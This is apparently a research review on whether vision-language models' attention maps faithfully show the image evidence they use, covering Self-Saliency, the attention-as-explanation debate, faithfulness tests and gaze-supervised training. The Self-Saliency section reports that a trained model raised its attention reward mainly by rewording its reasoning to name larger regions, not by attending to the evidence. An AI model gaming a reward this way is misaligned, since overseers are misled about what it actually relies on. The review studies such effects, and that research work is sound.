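Berger and colleagues used a training method called Self-Saliency to try to make a model's attention match the regions it cites. The method takes its target regions from the reasoning the model has just written, so the targets can change with each response.

The method first splits the reasoning at full stops and line breaks. A small classifier then keeps only the steps that describe the image, such as "there is a red car on the left", and drops plans and deductions. For each remaining step, a grounding model called Grounding DINO draws boxes around the objects mentioned. All the patches inside these boxes form the target region u. The method averages the attention from the words of the step to each patch and calculates

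φ = (mean attention inside u) / (highest attention on any patch)

In the earlier nine-patch example, the evidence patches had weights of 0.20 and 0.15 and the sink had 0.30. If the model's reasoning mentions the object in those two patches, φ is 0.175/0.30, or 0.58. If the sink's weight falls to 0.20 and the difference goes to other patches outside the region, φ rises to 0.88, although the weights inside the region haven't changed. A perfectly even map would score 1 whatever the model mentions.

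The score uses two heads in layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B. Berger and colleagues chose them because high scores in these heads correlated with correct answers. They first trained the model on examples of written reasoning. Then the model wrote eight responses to each of about 8,000 questions, and reinforcement learning made the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward was the sum of 0.4 times the average φ, two terms for a correct answer, and one term for the right format.

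The team tested the result on 25 benchmarks, along with versions trained on other targets.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 |
| After training on written reasoning | 62.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no attention reward | 63.5 |
| Target: fixed rectangle in the centre | 63.4 |
| Target: objects named in the question | 63.3 |
| Target: annotators' boxes (Saliency-R1) | 63.6 |
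| Target: objects named in the reasoning (Self-Saliency) | 64.3 |

Self-Saliency had the highest mean and came first on nine benchmarks, more than any other method in the main comparison. The attention reward added 0.8 points to the mean compared with the same training without it, raising scores on 16 benchmarks and lowering them on nine. The largest gain, from 59.8 to 64.7, was on SalBench, which tests whether models detect visually prominent features. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, the score fell from 57.1 to 55.7, and the original model had scored 63.2. The paper's error bars cover the choice of questions but not repeated training runs, so a difference of 0.8 points could partly be due to chance.

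### Did the attention change, or the text?

A model can earn this reward by moving its attention to the objects it mentions, or by mentioning objects where its attention already is. Berger and colleagues found that it mostly did the second. On 100 held-out questions, average response length fell from 230 to 150 tokens. The regions its steps referred to also grew, apparently from about 53% to 57% of the image. Attention has a much larger region to match when the model writes "the court" instead of "the ball near the player's left foot".

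To separate the two effects, the team ran the versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 pieces of reasoning, 100 from each version, so only the attention could differ. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the mentioned regions was 46.2% for both versions. Across all the heads in layer 22, it rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1% (p < 0.001).

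If the regions did cover more than half of the image, evenly spread attention would have put more than half of its weight inside them, so the two rewarded heads still slightly favoured the rest of the image after training. Their maps did change, but most of the attention that left the corners went to other patches along the border, and less went to the centre. This raises φ by lowering the highest value on the map, without bringing more attention to the objects the model mentions.

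### Attention at the border of the image

These corner patches are part of a wider pattern. Berger and colleagues ran four models on 1,800 questions and averaged the attention to each patch over all layers and heads. They divided each area's share of attention by its share of the patches, so a value of 1 means average attention. The figures for the annotated boxes show how often those boxes covered each area.

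| Source | Border patches | All other patches | Highest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (corner) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (corner) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (corner) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (corner) |
| Annotated boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

Every model attended more to the border, whereas the annotated evidence tended to be nearer the middle, so an average attention map will disagree with a central box to some extent whatever the question. Individual heads can differ from these averages, and some, such as the localisation heads, follow objects closely. The border pattern does not explain the gain from Self-Saliency, because the version trained on a central rectangle did no better than the version without an attention reward.

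### Detecting boxes around the wrong object

A mismatch between a model's internal state and the box it writes can help find errors. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes...*, tested this with phrases that each describe one object in a photograph. Their main comparison used the model's hidden state rather than its attention. This hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the last token of the prompt inside the model, just before the model writes the first coordinate.

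For each of six models, the team fitted a linear formula that predicts the written box from this state. The training data were about 2,000 of the model's own boxes, right or wrong, so the formula needed no annotations. For a new photograph, they compared the predicted box with the written one:

residual = 1 − IoU(predicted box, written box)

The residual is 0 if the boxes are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The predictions were rough. In the three models for which the paper compares them, 39% to 47% of the predicted boxes were right, compared with 85% to 88% of the written boxes. But a rough prediction can still show that a written box is around another object if the objects are large enough and far enough apart.

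Cui and colleagues counted a box as on the wrong object if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.1. Such boxes made up 28% to 48% of each model's errors on a test set of 1,200 phrases. The residual distinguished them from correct boxes with an average AUROC of 0.81 across the six models. The AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.63 when they substituted the box predicted for a different photograph, so the formula did not just capture where objects usually are.

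The residual works best when combined with another error score. The team added it to a score that predicts, also from the hidden state, how much the box would change if the model answered again. Reviewing the fifth of answers with the highest combined scores would catch 60.7% of the wrong-object boxes, compared with 50.5% using the other score alone. The share of *all* errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%. The residual also raised the AUROC of a score based on attention inside the written box, by an average of 0.089 for wrong-object errors in four Qwen models.

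When a model boxed the wrong object, the box predicted from its state tended to lie partway towards the right one. This suggests that the state sometimes contains information about the right object that the written box does not reflect. However, part of the signal arises because some photographs are difficult for every model. When one model was right about a phrase and another boxed the wrong object, the residual identified which model had erred only 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method is also unlikely to help with small objects, because the predicted position is typically off by about a tenth of the image's width or height.

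### What a mismatch can show

None of these studies reports how well a model's attention while answering a question matches the box it writes to support that answer. Self-Saliency comes closest, but a separate program draws its boxes. Cui and colleagues measure attention inside boxes the model writes, but they measure it while the model is writing the coordinates, and they use it to predict errors in a task where the box is the whole answer. Attention at that point could match the box perfectly even if the model had used another part of the image to answer an earlier question.

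If the cited box and the attention map don't match, the box cannot stand in for the map, and the mismatch can be a reason to check the answer. It does not show that the citation is false or that the attended region produced the answer. If a model answers "clay" and cites the floor, but the brightest patch in its attention map is in a corner, the corner may be an attention sink that contributes almost nothing. Another head may have attended strongly to the floor, or the image encoder may have mixed information from the floor into other tokens. When a separate program draws the box, it may also have picked out the wrong object.

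Researchers could easily test some of these explanations by scoring the same attention map against the box that the model cites for a different question about the same photograph. If the map matches both boxes equally well, the agreement probably comes from features of the photograph that attract attention whatever the question. If the map better matches the box cited for its own question, at least part of the agreement is specific to the answer. Testing whether the answer depended on that region would still require changing the image or the model's internal state.

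## Does agreement show that the model relied on the region?

Readers often take a high agreement score as evidence that a model relied on the region its map highlights. That inference depends on an argument that is easier to test when written out:

1. People need region R to answer the question.
2. The model's map highlights R.
3. A map that highlights what people need shows what the model used.
4. Therefore, the model used R.

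Suppose a model recognises boats by the water around them because almost every boat in its training photographs was afloat. It answers "yes" to "Is there a boat?" whenever it detects enough water. For a photograph of a boat on a lake, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The probability drops only to 0.93 if a researcher paints out the boat and leaves the lake, but to 0.20 if she keeps the boat and replaces the lake with grass.

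Suppose one mapping method highlights the boat in this photograph and another highlights the lake, which is what the model relied on. The boat map agrees with where people look but does not show what the model relied on. The lake map is faithful, but it scores badly for agreement because it misses an annotator's box around the boat. The model's answer is also correct, so neither accuracy nor agreement would reveal its reliance on the lake. That would show up only when someone tested the model on a photograph of a boat on a trailer.

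### What people need and what the map highlights

People need to see the boat in this example, because they could only guess if someone covered it. Human attention datasets usually support a weaker claim. In VQA-HAT, the regions that people sharpened were nearly sufficient for answering, but another region might have worked equally well.

A model may be able to answer correctly without a region that people need. Training rewards any pattern that leads to right answers, and in this model's training photographs the water predicted the right answer as well as the boat did.

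A researcher can measure whether an attention map highlights the region, but a model has many maps. The boat model has at least two, and if the researcher picks the one that matches the annotator's box, she has assumed what she wanted to show.

A slight disturbance to an image can also move a classifier's attention to the wrong region, as examples in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) show. Hu and colleagues measure stability by the share of the k highest-ranked patches that stay in the top k, so if four of the top ten remain, the overlap is 0.4. An unstable map can still be faithful, although they treat stability as part of faithfulness. If the disturbance also changes the prediction, the map may reflect a real change in what the model does. This is a good reason for their second requirement, that the prediction should stay stable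 too.

### Attention as an explanation in text models

The main difficulty is the claim that a map highlighting what people need also shows what the model used, which assumes that the map is faithful. Researchers were already debating whether attention weights are faithful in 2019, mostly using models that classified short texts.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their main models used an LSTM to produce a hidden state for each word, then made a prediction from the attention-weighted sum of these states.

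They used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, to compare the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1 with either. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word separately, τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

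Next, Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model's attention picked out the word "waste". Different weights that picked out "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and found many such cases in every dataset.

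Suppose, for example, that the LSTM has spread the review's negative tone across the hidden states of two words, so that either state alone would give a score of 2.0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 2.0, and swapping them reverses the attention map but still gives 2.0. Jain and Wallace suspect that this kind of mixing causes the weak correlations, and the better results with the word-by-word encoder fit their explanation.

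Changing the attention weights did change the prediction when a model predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive. A question about one printed word in a photograph may be more like this case than like a film review.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, that irrelevant words may lower τ, and that a prediction can have several valid explanations.

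In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith tested attention by setting the weights of chosen inputs to zero. Liu and colleagues, who devised the faithfulness violation test in 2022, report that Serrano and Smith found a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the prediction. Zeroing a weight tests reliance more directly than checking whether a different set of weights would give a similar prediction, because it removes what the model took from a word.

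### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights separately for each text, after training. The components that compute a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, and no actual model had produced the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that finding another explanation does not make the original one false.

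In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The drop was larger for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They set the news datasets aside because being able to shuffle the weights of a model that barely needs attention is little evidence about attention in models that do need it.

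They also retrained the same model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied a good deal between these ordinary models, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete rival models to copy the original's predictions while attending differently. Training minimised

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

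where a larger λ puts more emphasis on attending differently. The rivals succeeded. On film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention was on average more than halfway to the maximum possible difference. For a given change in predictions, however, the rivals' attention differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

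Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the two sets of weights by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival model's weights. The pattern was similar on two of the other three datasets. On the third, about types of anaemia, the rival model's weights worked as well as the original ones.

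Trained attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter for a task. However, much like agreement with human annotators, the simpler model's success confirms that the weights fall on informative words but does not show whether the original model depended on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the comparison with gradients and deletion is convincing. They also confirm, using their own adversarially trained models, that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions. They say this should make researchers cautious about seeking a single faithful account of a model in its attention. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

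In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning), though they ran no rival experiment. Their distinction makes the dispute look smaller, because Jain and Wallace had attacked attention as a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to using human labels to test faithfulness, and this objection applies to the boat example. People's preference for the map of the boat shows that they find it plausible, but doesn't show that the model relied on that region.

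In a 2022 review of the debate, Bibal and colleagues argue, as Ayyar and colleagues summarise it, that attention may not be *the* explanation of a model's behaviour but can be *an* explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites the argument that attention's usefulness depends heavily on the task, and notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments. This middle position is reasonable but too weak to support the argument about region R, which requires the map to show what the model used for a particular answer.

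In a later, stronger defence of attention, *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) say that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate what they call efficient attention and report that it gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting a model's output in text tasks that require context. If they are right, part of a model's attention has a causal role, but a researcher would still have to separate that part from the rest before comparing it with an annotator's box.

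### Value vectors and mixed patches

These problems also apply to image patches. As attention sinks show, a bright patch can contribute very little, because the map leaves out the value vectors that the weights multiply. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists remedies for raw attention, including a proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to account for the size of the vectors.

A vector's size alone does not show whether a region supported the model's answer, because a vector also has a direction and can lower that answer's score. Suppose the boat receives a weight of 0.5, the lake 0.2 and the sky 0.3. For each unit of weight, the boat's vector raises the score for "yes" by 0.1, the lake's raises it by 2.0 and the sky's lowers it by 1.0.

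| Patch | Weight | Effect per unit of weight | Contribution to "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lake | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Sky | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |

The boat is brightest on the attention map, although the answer comes mainly from the lake. If the vectors' sizes are in proportion to their effects, a map that corrects for size will rank the lake first. But it will also rank the sky second as support for "yes", when the sky counts against that answer.

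Earlier layers mix information between patches, so the token at the boat's position may also hold a good deal of information about the lake. Attention to that token highlights the boat on the map, even if the information about water produced the answer. The boat map could therefore arise even when the method was chosen carefully.

Because of this mixing, "the model relied on the region" can mean that it relied on the late-layer token at that position or on that part of the photograph. Replacing the token at the boat's position might change the answer even if painting out the boat in the photograph would not. People who want to know whether a model uses the right evidence usually care about the photograph.

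### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) proposed tests that need no human reference. According to *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), these tests check how maps change when a researcher randomises the model or its data. If a map stays the same after random numbers have replaced everything the model learned, the map can't be showing what the model learned.

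A high agreement score does not rule out this failure. Christian and colleagues' edge map agreed fairly well with people's gaze, so a method that mostly traces edges could also agree with it, whether the network was trained or random.

Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. Randomising the boat model might well change the map of the boat, but the original map would still misrepresent why the trained model answered "yes".

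### Getting the sign of an effect right

The faithfulness violation test that Liu and colleagues devised checks whether the most important region on a map pushes the model in the direction the map indicates. It takes the region x* with the largest weight, ignoring its sign, removes it, and calculates

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

where f is the model's confidence in its original answer. A violation occurs if w(x*) · ΔC is below zero, where w(x*) is the region's weight on the map. Suppose the sky has the largest weight, and removing it raises the model's confidence in "yes" from 0.80 to 0.86. ΔC is then −0.06. The weight is positive, so the product is negative and the map has failed.

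Liu and colleagues tested nine kinds of map on text models and four VQA models. On VQA 2.0, a standard set of questions about photographs, they compared raw attention with versions that used all or part of the gradient.

| Map | Violations on VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Attention | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 6% |

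Removing the region with the most attention made the model more confident for 40% of the tested answers. Raw attention and attention multiplied by the size of the vectors were among the worst methods in the wider comparison, probably because both give only positive weights.

The test records only whether confidence rose or fell, so a rise of 0.001 counts as much as a rise of 0.3. A sink that had almost no effect might fail the test about half the time by chance. So some of the 40% may be regions that hardly mattered rather than ones that worked against the answer. In either case, it would be wrong to say that the model gave its answer because of them.

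The test also covers only one region per map. Liu and colleagues found that the region with the second-largest weight usually did have the right sign. This may explain why raw attention did well on some other faithfulness tests with the same VQA models, since those tests combine the effects of many regions.

All four VQA models predate today's multimodal language models. In the researchers' experiments with two text datasets, adding layers increased violations for almost every method, which gives some reason to doubt that much deeper models would do better.

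### Evidence that attention can be faithful

Wu and colleagues are more favourable to attention. They tested ten kinds of map on vision transformers that classify images, with a measure called SaCo. It divides an image's pixels into groups, from the highest-scoring on the map to the lowest, and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour. A faithful map should give higher scores to the groups whose removal lowers the model's confidence more. For each pair of groups, SaCo adds the difference in their scores if the order is right and subtracts it if the order is wrong:

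F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers confidence by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.02. The top two are in the wrong order, so the difference between their scores, 0.3, counts against the total. The other two pairs are in the right order, so their differences, 0.5 and 0.2, count toward it. The total is 0.4, and dividing it by the sum of the three differences, 1.0, gives an F of 0.4. A perfect order gives 1, and random maps average 0.

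Attention-based maps generally did better than the alternatives, with the clear exception of raw attention. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attention from the last layer scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised this to 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.38, and doing both gave 0.46, the highest of the ten. Two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, scored 0.16 and 0.11. Chefer and colleagues' relevance method, which Wu and colleagues classify separately from the attention-based maps, scored 0.39.

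A score of 0.46 means that pairs with 73% of the total weight were in the right order, compared with 59% for raw attention and 50% by chance. The SaCo and violation test results both suggest that attention is a better guide to what matters when a method adds information about how attention affects the output, but neither makes a raw attention map good evidence of reliance.

Agreement with people and faithfulness can also rise together. Ayyar and colleagues tested seven methods, measuring how well each separated the places people looked at and how quickly the building classifier lost confidence as the highlighted patches were removed. The methods' rankings on these two measures have a rank correlation of 0.79. With only seven methods and large variation between images, this is suggestive at best.

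If the classifier uses the same parts of a building as people do, we would expect this pattern, because a more faithful map will agree more with the human one. For the boat model, a more faithful map would agree less. A researcher can't use agreement to choose a faithful method without first assuming that the model and people use the same evidence.

### Masking what a model attends to

The largest effect comes from DLR, a model that Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) built in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* by adding a module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes a smaller question about the image. The module uses that question to guide its attention over the image, then passes 32 vectors to the language model, which continues reasoning.

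When Zhu and colleagues masked the regions that received the most attention from this module, accuracy on V* fell from 83.8% to 36.5%, a drop of 47.3 points. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points, so general damage to the image can't explain most of the drop. Many of the model's correct answers must have depended on something in the high-attention regions.

This is good evidence about DLR, but not about attention maps in general. The map comes from the added module, not from the language model's own attention layers. During training, Zhu and colleagues also rewarded the module for matching the attention map of a separate vision model. Ordinary attention heads do not get this help in finding relevant regions.

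The experiment also does not show how the evidence reached the answer. The language model receives the image both directly and through the module, and masking a region removes it from both routes. V* questions are about small details, which random masks will usually miss. Masking an annotator's boxes would probably cause a large drop too, even if the model attended elsewhere. The result shows that the map identified evidence the model needed, which may be enough for an auditor.

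The same experiment would show that the map of the boat is misleading, because masking the boat would barely change the model's confidence, while masking the lake would change it a lot.

### What an intervention adds to agreement

Agreement alone supports the claim that a map looks reasonable to people and marks the region they would use. It is also some evidence that the model relied on the region, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the map would highlight the region even if the model did not rely on it.

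Suppose a researcher knows nothing about the training photographs and puts the odds that a model used the boat at 4 to 1. The map highlights the boat in 90% of cases where the model used it. It also highlights the boat in 60% of cases where the model did not, because boats are prominent and maps often highlight prominent objects. Seeing the boat highlighted multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. The odds become 6 to 1, and the probability that the model used the boat rises from 80% to about 86%.

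She then paints out the boat. Suppose this would change the answer in 90% of cases where the model used the boat and 10% of cases where it did not. If the errors of the two tests are unrelated, a changed answer multiplies the odds that the model used the boat by 9, to 54 to 1, a probability of about 98%. An unchanged answer lowers the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. These figures are invented, but the imbalance between the tests is likely whenever a map tends to highlight the region whether or not the model uses it.

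The map is still useful for choosing where to intervene, because even a 14-by-14 grid has far too many combinations of patches to test one by one. The cropping experiments with TextVQA used maps in this way, and the gain in accuracy showed that many of the maps had highlighted useful evidence. A researcher could also intervene on a sample of questions, measure how often the model relied on the region when the map matched it, and apply that rate to similar questions. The rate may not hold for other kinds of photographs, such as boats on trailers.

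Covering only the region that people need can be misleading. If the model still answers "yes" with the boat painted out, the researcher learns that it did not need the boat, but not whether it used the lake. To find out, she has to cover other regions too, especially any that a different map highlights. Some models could use either the boat or the lake and would still answer "yes" with one of them hidden, so she should cover them separately and together.

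Suppose the map highlighted the boat before any of these tests. If covering the boat changes the answer and covering other regions of the same size does not, the researcher can say that the model relied on the boat to answer this question and that the map correctly highlighted it. Without these tests, agreement between the map and an annotator's box would not justify either claim.

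## Does training a model to attend to the evidence improve its answers?

Training a model to attend to the evidence usually raises its accuracy a little. Researchers do this by adding a term to the training objective that favours agreement between the model's attention and human gaze or annotated boxes. The gain doesn't show that the model now uses the evidence, since an extra training term can help for other reasons. A good check is to train a second model in the same way towards the wrong regions. If it improves just as much, the location of the regions did not matter. Few studies have run this check.

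### A loss and a reward

One method adds a penalty, called a loss, for the difference between the model's map and a target map. Pani and Yang (2025), in *Gaze-VLM*, use

loss = L_answer + λ · Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ / hᵢ)

where L_answer is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words, aᵢ is the model's attention to patch i, hᵢ is that patch's share of human gaze, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two maps are identical.

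Suppose people gave 0.9 of their gaze to the floor and 0.1 to the player. A model that divides its attention equally has a divergence of 0.51. If it moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The penalty is largest when the model attends to places people hardly looked at, and smaller when it neglects a place where they did look. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty, which directly changes how the network calculates attention.

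The other method is reinforcement learning. In *Saliency-R1*, the reward for a response is

reward = r_answer + r_format + (Σ of sᵢ inside the box) / (Σ of sᵢ over the whole image)

where r_answer is 1 for a correct answer, r_format is 1 for a response in the required form, and sᵢ is the score of patch i on an attribution map. If the nine-patch map from the earlier example were scored this way, its evidence patches would earn 0.35. This signal acts on whole responses, so a model can raise its reward by writing something different, as the model trained with Self-Saliency mostly did.

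Training with a loss could also make the boat model highlight the boat while it still bases its answer on the water, so a map that was faithful before training needs to be tested again afterwards.

### The first attempts

In *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017) wanted to train a model on human attention, but VQA-HAT covered only about a tenth of the questions in the original VQA dataset, so they built a Human Attention Network to predict the missing maps. It makes three rough maps from the image and the question, then merges them with a small recurrent network.

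The network's maps had a rank correlation of 0.668 with the human maps in VQA-HAT, compared with 0.623 between different people's maps. A score above the human ceiling doesn't mean that the network located the evidence better than people did. The merging step was essential, because a plain average of three maps scored only 0.411.

Qiao and colleagues generated human-like attention maps for every question in VQA v2.0 and trained a VQA model to match them, using squared difference as the loss. Accuracy rose from 61.55% to 61.66% with one attention map in the model, and from 61.84% to 61.99% with two. Counting questions improved most, by about 0.4 points. They conclude that human-like attention helps, but gains this small could come from the random starting point of training, and they don't report repeated runs or a comparison with wrong maps.

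Another problem with the design is that the loss applied only to a further map, which a recurrent network produced from the maps that weighted the image. This further map had no part in choosing the answer. The recurrent network could learn to make it human-like without much change in the original maps.

Sood, Kögel and colleagues, in *Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering*, built human-like attention into the model instead of using it as a target. Their model, MULAN, takes predicted human attention to the question and the image from two other models, and multiplies it into the attention scores:

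weights = softmax(αᵢ · qᵢKᵀ / √d)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i, K holds the keys of all the tokens, and αᵢ is the predicted human attention to token i. Because αᵢ belongs to the token doing the attending, it changes how selective that token is and does not direct attention towards the places people look at. If two scores are 2 and 0, an αᵢ of 1 gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while an αᵢ of 0.1 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

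| Human-like attention added to | Accuracy on VQA v2.0 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.65% |
| Image only | 73.67% |
| Question only | 73.77% |
| Both | 73.98% |

Image attention alone added 0.02 points. The image model predicts where people look when they view a picture for three seconds. It never receives the question, so it is unlikely to have marked the evidence for a particular answer. The full gain of 0.33 points is also uncertain, because Sood and colleagues tried seven ways of placing the two signals in the network on the same test set, and the other six had accuracies from 71.55% to 73.73%. They did not try random values of αᵢ.

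### Larger gains on a harder test

Two methods from 2019 had much larger reported improvements on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For instance, if most bananas in the training questions are yellow, most in the test questions might be green. A model that has learned to answer "yellow" without using the picture then does badly.

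*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each image region affects the correct answer. It penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from the ranking people gave. HINT needed human attention maps for only 6% of the training data. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) penalises the model when a region that people marked as important raises the score of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. For example, the model is penalised if a marked fire hydrant raises the score of "yellow" more than that of the correct answer, "red". With important regions taken from people's written explanations, this method scored 49.5% on VQA-CP, roughly ten points above the model it started from.

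Both teams intended their methods to make a model rely on the evidence. Such a model should do well on VQA-CP, but so should any model that has learned the common answers less thoroughly.

### When the wrong regions work too

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this second explanation in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*. They trained the same starting model with HINT and with self-critical reasoning, changing only which regions the methods treated as important. They used regions people had marked, regions people had considered unimportant, or regions chosen at random.

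The choice of regions made almost no difference. Without either method, the model answered about 40% of the VQA-CP test questions correctly. With either, it answered roughly 48% to 49% correctly, whether the regions were relevant, irrelevant or random, and these versions mostly differed by a few tenths of a point. The gain of eight or nine points therefore could not have come from learning where the evidence was.

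Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. As expected if they are right, the models trained with these methods did worse on their own training questions. They also did worse on the ordinary VQA v2.0 dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, so learning them improves accuracy.

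The team then removed the regions altogether. For a small, fixed part of the training data, they penalised the model for giving *any* answer a high score. This penalty needs no human attention data and contains no information about the image, yet it also brought accuracy to almost 49%.

This is strong evidence against treating the original gains as proof of better grounding. Training a model on the location of the evidence could still help, though. On VQA-CP, unlearning the common answers helps so much that it could hide a small benefit from better attention, and the study covers only one family of models.

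In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) also argue that the model's input may lack the evidence it is trained to use. These models receive a list of numbers from a detection program rather than the pixels inside a box, and the program may have missed the object or mistaken it for something else. If the numbers for the hydrant's box describe a post, training the model to rely on that box is little better than training it to rely on a random one. Reich and Schultz found that the methods became considerably more effective once they corrected the evaluation so that the model's input contained the relevant information.

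Their reply explains how a real benefit could have gone unnoticed in 2020, but it does not support the original interpretation of the gains on VQA-CP, where random regions worked as well as relevant ones. Later methods therefore need the same random-region control, using inputs that contain the evidence.

### Gaze recorded during everyday tasks

Pani and Yang trained five vision-language models on videos from cameras that people wore while they cooked, talked or moved about, using the wearer's gaze as the target attention map. The models described what the wearer was doing or what would happen in the next two seconds. A program scored each description by how similar its meaning was to that of a reference description written by GPT-4V.

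Training with human gaze data raised all five models' scores. OpenFlamingo, the best-scoring model, improved from 0.653 to 0.751 on predicting the future and from 0.718 to 0.785 on describing the present. The share of the ten most attended patches that fell within the human gaze map rose from 42% to 68%. Most of the gain remained on a second set of videos that the models had not trained on.

The gaze in these results comes from the same person whose actions the model predicts, and people tend to look at an object just before they reach for it. A gaze map that marks the chocolate on the counter is therefore partly a clue to what that person will do next. The gaze of someone looking at a photograph to answer a question provides no such clue. When the models described a single frame instead of a sequence, gaze training raised the score by only 0.012.

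Pani and Yang ran several controls with OpenFlamingo on the prediction task.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.653 |
| Gaze layers added, gaze loss turned off | 0.632 |
| Two other attention layers added, no gaze | 0.670 |
| Gaze drawn on the input images | 0.687 |
| Gaze loss, one gaze point per frame | 0.651 |
| Gaze loss, points combined over 200 milliseconds | 0.751 |

Extra layers alone explain little of the improvement. However, the two versions with extra layers and no gaze differ by almost 0.04, which suggests roughly how much the score can vary for reasons unrelated to gaze.

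Single gaze points gave no benefit, while the combined map gave a large one. This is puzzling because people often keep their eyes on one place for about 200 milliseconds, so the combined map should usually lie close to the single point. Pani and Yang suggest that a single point may be recorded while the eye is moving, and that forcing attention into too small an area can do harm. Both explanations are plausible. The comparison at least shows that not every target map is a useful regulariser.

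It does not replace a control with wrong regions, which the paper does not report. Gaze from a different video would be the natural choice because it would have the same spread and centre bias as the real gaze. In a further experiment, gaze predicted by another program also improved results on a standard test of which object a person will use next. Approximate targets can evidently help, though nobody knows how approximate they can be.

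Pani and Yang also did not test whether the trained map was faithful. The rise in overlap shows that the loss worked as designed. A blind evaluator found invented objects or actions in 28 of 200 descriptions after gaze training, compared with 41 of 200 before. This drop is consistent with the model using the image better, but it is only borderline significant if the two sets of descriptions are treated as independent samples. Covering the most attended patches and scoring the descriptions again would be a more direct test of faithfulness.

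### Rewarding overlap with a box

*Saliency-R1* computes its map more carefully than most methods do. It multiplies each patch's attention weight by what the patch's token contributes, and keeps only the part that directly raises the score of the word being written, so attention sinks score low. It also traces the route from the image through the written reasoning to the answer, so a patch scores highly only if it contributed to the answer through that reasoning.

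The map did well in tests of faithfulness before training. On a set of photographs to be captioned, removing the 5% of pixels that the map ranked highest reduced the model's normalised confidence in the words it had generated to 71%, compared with 84% for raw attention and 76% for the next best method. But this test used the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had not yet been trained to produce a good-looking map.

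The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on 8,080 questions with annotated boxes. Its average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher than that of a version trained without the overlap term in the reward. The share of the attention map inside the annotated box rose from 19.3% in the original model to 30.1%. The version without the overlap term reached 25.3%, so more than half of the increase occurred without it.

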